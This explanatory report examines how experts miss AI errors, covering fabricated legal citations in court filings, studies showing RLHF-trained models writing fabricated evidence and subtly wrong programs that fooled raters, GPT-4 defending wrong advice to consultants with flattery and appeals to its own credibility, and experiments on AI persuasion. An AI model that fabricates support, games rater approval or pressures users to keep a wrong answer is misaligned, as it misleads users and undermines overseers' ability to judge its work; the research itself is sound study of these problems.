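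Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff. A senior lawyer at Ellis George was preparing for another trial, so he emailed an outline to two lawyers at K&L Gates. He did not mention in the email that he had compiled it with help from CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI, which are products for lawyers, and Google's Gemini. The K&L Gates team and an Ellis George associate then wrote the brief, adding most of the citations themselves and keeping some from the outline. A K&L Gates partner read the draft and later stated that he had not doubted the citations, because he had worked with the outline's author for years. He had assumed that someone would check them before filing, but nobody checked them thoroughly.

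Wilner received the brief on 14 April. He later wrote that he "was persuaded (or at least intrigued) by the authorities that they cited", so he looked the decisions up. He could not find *Booth*, and a long quotation from another, real case was made up. He emailed the lawyers, who filed a new version the same day without the two bad citations. It still contained about six other errors from the AI. Wilner learned about these errors and the use of AI only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath. In all, about nine of the original brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

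On 5 May he threw out the plaintiff's briefs on the issue, refused her request for the documents, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. About $26,100 of this covered the fees for his work on the false citations. He did not penalise any individual lawyer.

The lawyers at K&L Gates relied on a colleague without knowing that AI was involved, so warnings about AI would have been little help to them. Wilner is the better example of an expert misled by a fluent error, because he read the argument and found it at least partly convincing. He found the fakes because he wanted to read more, not because of his knowledge of the law, and he might not have looked up a duller citation. He wrote that the invented material had almost ended up in a judicial order.

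### False citations in judges' own orders

On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) describes the order's errors in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*. The order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations that had never been parties to the case, attributed to the law four phrases that are not in it, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record. The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, but it still cited a case that does not exist.

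Wingate explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, while drafting, and that the draft had reached the court's docket without the usual review. If so, the first order is another example of nobody checking. The corrected version is harder to explain that way, because by then the court knew the order contained errors. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out Wingate's later injunction against the law and ordered the case reassigned to a different judge. All three judges agreed on that outcome, but only two joined the part of the opinion that sets out the errors.

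An Oklahoma state judge who did his own research with ChatGPT told an investigator that an order he had drafted cited two cases that do not exist, according to the law firm Dechert's newsletter *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). In England, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that traces the reference to an AI answer generated during an internet search. Experts may therefore pick up AI output without deciding to consult a chatbot.

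In both *Lacey* and the Mississippi case, people who knew that a document contained errors replaced it with a version that contained more of them. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes an Oregon case in which a party deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law attached to them. The court called this a cover-up. A single invented citation is good evidence that others in the same document are wrong too, since they may come from the same tool and have escaped the same checks. An expert who corrects only the errors someone else pointed out is assuming without reason that the rest of the document is sound.

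### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It covers decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material, and some in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. According to Vaquill, the database listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of about 712 in late December 2025. A separate tracker, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom by late October 2026.

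Vaquill counts 885 American entries involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, then reached 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined which lawyers were involved in 114 American cases from the database, covering June 2023 to early October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices in these cases were solo practices, and another 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, of which 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved an AI tool from Westlaw.

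Pfefferkorn suggests that lawyers in small practices are short of time and support, so AI tools are especially attractive to them. That is plausible, but the 90% figure doesn't show that these lawyers are more careless than those at large firms, because small and solo practices also dominate the profession. A fair comparison would require knowing how many AI-assisted filings each group produced. Large firms make these mistakes too. The sample includes both firms from *Lacey*, one of which, K&L Gates, has more than 1,000 lawyers.

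The comparison between lawyers and people representing themselves has the same weakness. Nobody knows how many filings each group wrote with AI, or whether courts are equally likely to catch each group's mistakes. The higher count for people representing themselves therefore doesn't show that they make these errors at a higher rate than lawyers, or how much legal training protects against invented citations.

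Nor does the database give an error rate for lawyers who use AI. Let N be the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI, r the share of those filings that contained an invented citation, and d the share of these that a court detected and discussed in a decision. The number of entries is then

entries = N · r · d

The database counts only the faulty filings that courts detected, so estimating how often AI-assisted filings contain invented citations also requires knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and what share of the faulty ones courts detected. If lawyers prepared a million filings with AI in 2026 and courts detected half of the faulty ones, the 361 entries would imply that 0.07% of the filings contained an invented citation. If lawyers prepared only 100,000 and courts detected 2% of the faulty ones, the rate would be 18%.

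For the same reason, a rise in the number of entries could mean that more lawyers use AI, that they check less, or that judges and opponents have become better at spotting fakes. In one Kansas case, an automated reference checker built by Charlotin found at least two invented citations that the court had not confirmed. The database probably also contains too few of the subtler errors, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the argument, because someone has to read the case to notice them, whereas a search is enough to show that a case doesn't exist.

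### How often legal tools are wrong

Researchers who test AI tools can calculate error rates because they know how many outputs they checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools that search for relevant documents before answering hallucinated, or produced false information, at rates of 17% to 33%. Pfefferkorn notes that the article tested companies' claims that their legal tools avoided hallucinations or were free of them. Lawyers have also encountered hallucinations in practice. Vaquill describes an April 2026 case in which a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, and an appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted companies.

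In a newer study, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave eight generations of free ChatGPT models the same hundred or so legal drafting tasks and checked more than 8,000 citations. Early versions of GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement did not last, and GPT-5.1 had a hallucination rate of 6.57%. OpenAI has released stronger models since then, and lawyers can pay for better ones. The 6.57% rate is also not comparable with the 17% to 33%, because the tools and tasks were different.

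Even a low rate per citation can spoil many briefs. If each citation has a 6.57% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that a brief with ten citations contains at least one false one is

1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹⁰ ≈ 49%

For a brief with 27 citations, like the one in *Lacey*, the figure is 84%. False citations probably cluster in some briefs, which would make the true figures lower. But a lawyer who checks two or three citations and finds them sound still has little reason to trust the rest.

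AI can do some of this checking. Liu and colleagues planted five kinds of error in excerpts from briefs that lawyers had filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI-written text was common. They added some material from an older dataset, for a total of 1,300 test items, and asked models to find the errors. GPT-5 caught 82.8% of the errors when it could search legal databases and the web, nearly 20 percentage points more than when it could not.

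| Seeded error | What a checker needs | Caught by GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A database of cases | 100% |
| The reference leads to a different case from the one named | A database of cases | 97.1% |
| The quoted words are not in the case | The text of the decision | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the claim | The text of the decision | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | The official page numbers | 18.2% |

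GPT-5 missed most of the wrong page numbers because free databases often omit the official ones. The table doesn't show how often GPT-5 rejected a correct citation, which matters to a lawyer who has to follow up each warning. But software can evidently do the simplest check very reliably, which is whether a case exists. That leaves lawyers to decide whether a real case supports the argument. GPT-5 missed about one in six errors of that kind, and legal training is more useful there.

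GPT-5 also found more than ten slips in the original briefs that their human authors had overlooked, such as a reference to volume 216 of a series when the case is in volume 276. Some errors in a brief written with AI may therefore be ordinary human mistakes. The senior lawyer in *Lacey* said he could not tell whether the tools had returned false information or he had miscopied their output, though a miscopied volume number would not explain a case that doesn't exist.

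These tests measure software, so they don't show how often lawyers accept false citations. Researchers could measure that by planting some in otherwise sound briefs and counting how many the lawyers catch, much as Biro and colleagues did with doctors and drafted messages. Recording which cases each lawyer looked up would also help separate errors the lawyers didn't check from errors they checked and missed, a difference that court records rarely show.

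### Scientists who did not check the references

In a small study, *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) observed ten scientists and engineers as they judged an AI's answers. The participants were recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center and had 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three papers they had written and asked 12 questions about them. An AI system searched the papers and answered with citations. In a two-hour session, the experts thought aloud as they read the answers for the first time.

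In the first part of the session, the experts pointed out any faults they noticed. All ten found places where the AI had misunderstood a paper, and eight found wrong details in answers that were otherwise right. They compared the answers with the papers and were strict about numbers, tables and equations, but only one set out to check the citations. One expert noticed a false reference by chance, because the AI had got the expert's own name wrong.

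In the second part, the experts worked through 34 questions about possible errors, including errors in citations. The paper's table lists eight experts who found false citation details at this stage, but its text names only five. By either count, several experts could find such errors once prompted to look. The prompting may not fully explain this result, since the second part also gave them more time with the same answers, and no group took a second look without the questions.

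When the researchers developed the list of errors, they found that some false references were to real papers but gave the wrong authors, journal or identification number. One answer cited page 13 of a ten-page article, and another cited table 19 of a paper with only four tables. A reader who recognises the paper may see no reason to check such details.

The system ran on Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model that is much weaker than today's leading ones, so the study can't show how often current systems make these mistakes. The researchers also didn't plant a known number of errors, so the results don't give a false-acceptance rate. They do show what experts chose to check when nobody told them what to look for. The conditions were also favourable, because the experts knew the papers better than anyone. A peer reviewer judges references that are mostly to other people's work, and so is less likely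 to notice a wrong name by accident.

The experts found the 34-question checklist tiring. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that software could first compare references with digital libraries, leaving experts to look for errors that only they would recognise. For example, when one scientist asked what a diffractive optic is, the AI answered that it changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffraction, which sounds reasonable to a lay reader. The scientist objected that such a device works by diffraction alone. A search for missing references would not have revealed the AI's error.

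## Wrong answers that argue their case to raters and consultants

The researchers in Lahore planted errors in ChatGPT's advice, and the invented court cases were accidents. Neither kind of error had been shaped to convince the reader. Training can shape errors this way, because developers often reward models for answers that people approve of. A conversation can have a similar effect when a user questions a wrong answer and the model replies with more arguments for it.

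### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. In the usual version, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, r. A standard formula converts the scores of answers A and B into the probability that a rater prefers A:

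P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. In the last step, the chatbot writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward model is used in place of the raters because paying people to judge every answer would cost too much.

Nothing in this process checks whether an answer is true. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. One answer gives the right year but adds that sources differ. The other gives a wrong year and names the minister who cut the ribbon. If raters don't look it up, 60% might prefer the second answer. The reward model then learns to score it about 0.4 points higher, and the chatbot becomes more likely to add such details to right and wrong answers alike. Training tends to remove errors that raters catch, because they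 lower the score, but an answer with an error that raters miss scores as high as a correct one.

A group's false-acceptance rate can change with the model it is judging. A developer might measure the rate on one model, train the next model on the same group's verdicts, and find that the group now misses more errors. Hiring experts would make the reward more accurate, but training would still favour whatever errors the experts overlook.

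### Raters before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. They had people judge answers from two small open models, before and after RLHF, on tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading comprehension task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote a paragraph defending its choice. The raters were 35 freelancers, all native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a programming puzzle. They could run it on their own test inputs.

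Wen and colleagues paid raters more for correct verdicts. They also dropped applicants who did badly in a practice round, including some who blindly agreed with the model. The raters judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing which version of the model had written them.

The reading model's reward had two versions. One used a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions. The other used a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so programs were rewarded for passing the two easiest of a puzzle's tests, out of 34 on average. In a pilot, raters had relied on about 2.4 simple tests of their own per program.

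| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% and 58.5% | 40.8% and 48.2% | 31.3% and 45.7% |
| False-acceptance rate, before and after | 41.0% and 65.1% | 46.7% and 70.2% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, yet raters approved more of them. Raters judging the model trained with the task-specific reward were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

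The figures also show roughly how many more bad answers got through. As before, A is the approval rate and p the share of answers that are correct. Let E be the raters' error rate and W the share of all answers that are both wrong and approved. Raters err either by approving a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one, so adding A and E counts each right answer once and each wrongly approved answer twice:

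A + E = p + 2W

Since p hardly changed, W rose by about half the combined increase in A and E, which is about 11 points for reading with the task-specific reward, 8 points for reading with the general reward, and 14 points for programming. A developer who judged by approval would have recorded all three changes as improvements.

Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors on the trained model's answers, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. Raters also tried at least as hard on those answers. Those on the reading task used up their three minutes with both versions, while the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

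### How the wrong answers changed

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. One began by defending the first option and ended by supporting the second. After training, the arguments were more consistent and used evidence better, though some of the evidence was selective and some was invented. In one question about open-access journals, which are free to read, the wrong option was that redirecting funds to them would bring publishers more money. The untrained model defended this option in general terms, while the trained model cited economic studies with precise gains for Britain and Australia. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated, but a rater accepted the answer because of the statistics. Even real figures of this kind would not have supported the answer, because they concerned national economies rather than publishers'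 income.

After training, the model wrote incorrect programs that got past the raters' usual checks. In one puzzle, a clerk with an empty till sells 25-rouble tickets to a queue of people holding notes of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the program must work out whether the clerk can give everyone change. The untrained model's program looked back at the notes of the two previous customers without checking that there were two, and raters spotted the mistake easily. The trained model's program avoided this mistake and passed all five tests that its rater wrote, but it was still wrong.

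Wrong programs also became harder to read after training, with more branches and fewer separate, named functions. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, and the trained model's programs tended to pass simple tests. For another puzzle, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. Raters approved the trained model's program but found the fault in the untrained model's because its code was clearly laid out.

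For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for correctness, meaning the right option in the reading task or a program that passed every test. The models became more accurate, but raters' approval rose only slightly or even fell. Raters' false-acceptance rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. The reading model's explanations were unconvincing because the reward didn't depend on them, and many raters answered that they weren't sure. Changes in approval therefore don't reliably show whether answers have improved.

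An automated detector that checked a model's internal activity for signs of deception did little better than guessing on the incorrect programs in this experiment. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### Time pressure, reward design and the raters' expertise

The three-minute time limit is an obvious weakness. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so raters could search a passage for a quotation but not read it all. Wen and colleagues reply that much of the feedback developers collect comes from untrained, anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on an answer. That is a good defence if the question is how ordinary ratings go wrong, but the experiment can't show how a specialist with several hours would have done. The limit was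 the same before and after training, so it doesn't explain the rise in errors by itself, though raters with more time might have noticed that more of the evidence was invented.

Critics can also object that a model rewarded for passing two easy tests will naturally learn to write programs that pass easy tests. Wen and colleagues answer that this reward matched the raters' verdicts almost as well as the raters matched each other (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63), and better than the full set of tests did (0.49). For the reading task, the paper's list of training inputs includes the question and the options but not the passage. If the list is complete, the reward models could not have distinguished a real quotation from an invented one, which is a greater disadvantage than the raters had. However, some of the trained model's arguments do quote the passage, so the list may omit it.

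The general reward is the best answer to this objection, because it came from ordinary public preference data that nobody had collected to study deception. Training on it still raised the false-acceptance rate by 23.5 points, almost as much as training on the task-specific reward. The comparison with the correctness reward also suggests that the problem comes from what the developer rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. Developers now train models on many problems that software can check, which avoids the raters' blind spots, but automatic checks can also fail. The programming reward in this experiment was an automatic check, and it failed because it used only two easy tests.

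Wen and colleagues call their raters experts at one point, but the programmers were students without professional practice, so they were closer to trainees. The reading task required general skill, not professional knowledge. They acknowledge that they did not compare raters of different ability. Their experiment is good evidence that training a model on human approval can make raters worse at catching its errors, but it doesn't show how much better specialists would have done.

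Later studies examined models that researchers explicitly instructed to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 people discussed political issues with one of 19 models, some of which had extra training to make them more persuasive. The researchers assessed 466,769 of the models' factual claims. Where training or prompting made a model more persuasive, its claims also tended to be less accurate. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. They found no consistent advantage for the truth, and participants rated the model that misled them as more informative. Correcting participants afterwards reversed the effect. Both studies recruited members of the public, so they provide little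 evidence about how experts judge answers in their own field.

### Consultants on a task chosen to defeat GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; working paper 2023) describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). About half developed a new shoe through 18 smaller tasks, such as proposing ideas and writing a press release. Those who had GPT-4 finished more of these tasks, worked faster and got better marks.

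The other 373 consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. They had notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the interviews changed how a careful reader would interpret it. One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well.

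| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the recommendation (out of 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Unlike the first Lahore trial, this experiment included a group that worked without AI, so it measures the harm directly. Access to GPT-4 lowered the share of right answers by 14 percentage points without instruction and by 24.5 points with instruction. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the instruction did not reduce the harm.

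The researchers designed the task to produce this harm, so it is not typical of consulting work. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote on his blog, One Useful Thing, that they had used GPT-4's blind spots to make sure its answer would be wrong but convincing. They had found it hard to design such a task even in 2023, and a current model might well solve this one. The result is still relevant because professionals who could mostly solve the problem alone did so less often with a capable assistant.

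The consultants were all early in their careers. Those with less time at the firm were right about 12 percentage points less often than the others across the three groups combined. Experience therefore helped with the case, but this combined figure doesn't show whether experience helped consultants resist GPT-4's wrong answer.

The coherence scores came from other BCG consultants and from business students, none of whom knew the right answer. They gave higher scores to recommendations written with AI, even when those recommendations were wrong. The estimates imply that wrong answers written with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10, compared with about 6 for right answers written without it. The 7 is imprecise because it relies on a comparison with the 20 unaided consultants who got the case wrong. The graders were scoring clarity and persuasiveness, so they had not accepted the wrong answers as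 true. But a client who receives such a report doesn't know the right answer either, and may have little besides clarity and persuasiveness to judge it by.

Design students with footwear experience also marked the shoe tasks, and they favoured the AI-assisted answers by a wider margin than the original graders had. Dell'Acqua and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that AI-generated content had not simply fooled the graders. They may be right, but these tasks had no correct answers to check the marks against, and the same polish could have impressed both groups.

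### What happened when consultants pushed back

Steven Randazzo and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, studied the chat logs of BCG consultants who tried to check GPT-4's advice on what appears to be the same case. Walsh reports 72 such consultants in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Stackpole (2026) reports 244 in the whole study in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, which matches the number who had GPT-4 in the brand experiment. If the 72 are all those who challenged the model, fewer than a third did so.

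According to Walsh, GPT-4 usually kept its original conclusion and defended it in three stages. It first added statistics and analysis that supported the recommendation. When consultants pressed further, its replies included apologies, praise and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. After more questions, it combined all of these with appeals to its own credibility. In one reply it apologised for the confusion, then suggested that the consultant had not provided any financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

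Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education, objects that the study used GPT-4 from 2023 and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. The model's age is a real limitation, but the second objection is weaker, since 84.5% of the consultants who worked without AI reached the answer BCG's case designers had intended. A bigger problem is that all the consultants who used AI had the same model, and no comparison group got neutral replies. The logs are therefore evidence of how GPT-4 responded to a challenge, but not of how many people its replies persuaded. They also don't establish that training on human approval caused this behaviour, although such training would reward replies that satisfy a doubtful user.

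### Why questioning a model is a weak check

When a model stands by its answer, this is useful evidence only if it does so more often for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are right, and that when challenged it stands by 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The chance that an answer is right, given that the model has defended it, is

(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 71%

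The user has learned almost nothing from the questioning, and if the defence also makes the user more confident, the questioning has done harm. Suppose the user instead checks the answer against an independent source, and this check passes 95% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones. An answer that passes is then right about 92% of the time.

A model that changes its answer is not reliable evidence either. Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT a další chatboty mají znepokojivou slabinu*, a Czech news report, describes an experiment in which researchers pressed seven older models to accept false claims. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed a claim in 1.0% of replies when the researchers merely repeated it, and in 22.2% when they added fake citations and plausible reasoning. GPT-3.5's rate fell from 12.3% to 2.6%. Some models rejected a falsehood, confirmed it two messages later and then rejected it again. A user could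 take whichever reply they stopped at as the result of the check.

Asking a model for more detail can also put the user at a disadvantage. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI changed people's minds more effectively than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. These experts were doing the persuading, so the experiment doesn't show how easily experts are persuaded. It does suggest that a long exchange with a model is a poor way to test it, because each reply can contain more claims than the user has time to verify.

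The consultants could have caught the error because the interview notes contained evidence against the recommendation. GPT-4 could keep producing accurate calculations from the spreadsheet, but they would all share its misreading. Asking GPT-4 whether it was sure only requested another answer from the same source, while going back to the notes was a way to check the answer. Questions do help when they lead to something the user can verify independently, such as the line of an interview that supports a claim. Walsh reports that the researchers similarly recommend checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI systems as critics.

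A recent experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, suggests that professionals often don't notice how much a model's arguments have influenced them. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, 50 professional analysts used an AI agent to help them evaluate an advice programme for farmers. They had to make four choices of method, each between two defensible options. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue persuasively for that option without distorting the data.

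The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin toss set the agent's position, so analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it 50% of the time. The opposite toss would therefore have changed roughly 72% of their choices. Analysts who had a view beforehand dropped it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% had used the agent's arguments in at least one written justification, sometimes word for word, but only 15% acknowledged it. Neither option was wrong, so these figures measure influence and not error. The researchers had also deliberately made the agents' preferences stronger than normal.

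The agent had less influence on the final decision, which was whether to extend the programme to every farm. 54% of analysts favoured the extension when the agent recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent advised against it. By then the analysts had their own results, which they could compare with a fixed threshold of a 3–4% productivity gain. This check was not fully independent of the agent, since its earlier advice on methods could have changed the results.

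## What comparing lay and expert raters shows once a model surpasses the experts

When experts begin to miss the same errors as lay people, the two groups agree more closely, and a developer can easily mistake this for a sign that the model has improved.

### How the gap can close

In the earlier worked example, 70% of a model's answers were correct, and the gap between the lay and expert approval rates was 12 points. Suppose the developer trains a new model that is right 80% of the time. Both groups still accept 95% of the correct answers, but the errors are more convincing. Lay raters now accept 70% of the wrong answers and experts accept 65%, so the experts' approval rate is

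0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 89%

Lay raters approve 90% of answers. The developer sees approval rise in both groups and the gap shrink to one point. But the share of answers that are wrong and approved by experts has risen from 6% to 13%.

Part of this rise can happen without any new kind of error. In every hundred answers from the old model, experts caught 24 errors and missed 6. If the developer fixes ten of the errors they caught, 20 errors remain and experts still miss 6, so their false-acceptance rate rises from 20% to 30% even though they are as skilled as before. For the rate to reach 65%, the new model must also make errors that are harder to catch, as the models trained on human approval did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

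A much better model could produce the same approval rates.

| | Old model | New model, experts often misled | New model, few errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (p) | 70% | 80% | 93% |
| Lay false-acceptance rate | 60% | 70% | 24% |
| Expert false-acceptance rate | 20% | 65% | 9% |
| Lay approval rate | 84.5% | 90% | 90% |
| Expert approval rate | 72.5% | 89% | 89% |
| Wrong and approved by experts, out of all answers | 6% | 13% | 0.6% |

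A developer who has only the approval rates can't tell the last two columns apart. That requires knowing p, which the experts were supposed to reveal. Collecting more verdicts would make the approval rates more precise but wouldn't narrow down p.

Adding another rater tier helps only under the strong assumption that the tiers make their mistakes independently. When three tiers judge the same answers, the eight possible combinations of verdicts give the developer seven independent numbers. If the assumption holds and each tier is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, the developer can use these numbers to solve for the seven unknowns, which are p and each tier's h and f. But a fluent error tends to mislead several tiers at once, and the calculation then counts their agreement as evidence that the answer is right.

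### Correct answers that experts reject

Experts may also reject a correct answer because it goes beyond what they know. Suppose an older model is right 85% of the time, and experts accept 95% of its right answers. A newer model is right 95% of the time, but experts accept only 85% of its right answers because some depend on findings they haven't heard of. If experts accept 20% of each model's wrong answers, they approve 83.75% of the older model's answers and 81.75% of the newer one's, so the better model gets the lower approval rate. Lay raters might approve more of the newer model's answers than the older one's, and the developer could take the wider gap between lay and expert approval as proof that the newer model was fooling lay raters.

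A model would have lost a point for correctly answering one question in Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote for AI models. The question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second model accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model would accept a draft if both were the same model. The reference answer was less than 100% of the time, because computer chips can round numbers differently in different operations. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrected this to exactly 100%, which follows from the formula for accepting a draft. The original answer applied a real fact about hardware to a question about theory.

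A 2026 essay in JAMA argues that doctors who oversee an AI that outperforms them may make its results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises the essay's evidence, including a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI. In those experiments, combining people with AI improved results when the people alone were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Accepting the AI's wrong answers can't make the result worse than the AI's own, so the loss must come from people changing answers that were right. The essay also cites research showing that highly trained experts are especially prone to override algorithms. Two of its four authors have a financial interest in medical AI, and most of the medical evidence comes from simulated cases.

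### Physicians' answers on HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench test provides some of the clearest evidence that models have overtaken experts on a particular task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic health conversations and about 48,000 criteria for scoring the replies. A criterion might be that the reply tells the patient to seek urgent care. GPT-4.1 scores the replies, and it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

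OpenAI also had physicians write answers, both with and without a model's reply to work from. In September 2024, physicians who edited replies from the models of the time improved them, while those who wrote their own scored lowest. By April 2025, OpenAI's newer GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians, and physicians could no longer improve the replies. On the whole test, o3 scored 0.60, compared with 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

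The editing result matters more here than the physicians' low scores for their own replies. Those scores may reflect a lack of practice, since doctors don't normally write chat-style answers, as OpenAI acknowledges. But to improve a reply, a physician has to notice what is wrong or missing, just as an expert rater does.

The result suggests that one physician reading a reply had become a weaker check than a list of criteria that physicians had prepared in advance. It doesn't show that the models knew more than the medical profession, because physicians wrote those criteria and could still specify what a good reply should contain. The scoring also has a weakness, because GPT-4.1 graded its own replies along with the others.

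A harder version, HealthBench Professional, followed in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7 on it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians. About a third of the examples came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. OpenAI again built the test and ran its own models on it, though it has published the data.

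Before the launch, doctors tried the clinicians' product in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. That 99.6% includes any faulty responses the doctors failed to notice. If they accepted every sound response but missed two thirds of the faulty ones, as physicians did in the simulation with AI-drafted messages, then 1.2% of the responses were faulty, three times the 0.4% that the doctors rejected.

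In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), one group of physicians wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a second group of physicians compared them with answers from several models. Across 3,500 reviewed answers, the second group rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' and found that the model less often missed a red flag or failed to ask for information it needed.

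The physician who writes AI-Rx, a newsletter on healthcare, objects that the panel may have rewarded good communication instead of good reasoning. The panel rated accuracy separately from clarity, but fluency can raise both ratings. OpenAI did not report planting errors to see how many the panel would catch, so its result could mean that the model gives better advice or that its mistakes are harder to see.

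In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five internists compared an AI's discussions of difficult cases with those of doctors chosen by the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Without knowing which was which, they rated the AI's higher on every measure, including the quality and accuracy of its citations. They identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 trials, when guessing would have given about 31. One praised the AI's text for its "Human speech patterns". The internists seem to have noticed a real difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

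### Wrong reference answers in expert-written tests

Developers also rely on experts to write test questions with reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a point. These errors hardly affect the ranking of weak models, which get many questions with correct reference answers wrong, but they matter more as models get close to a perfect score.

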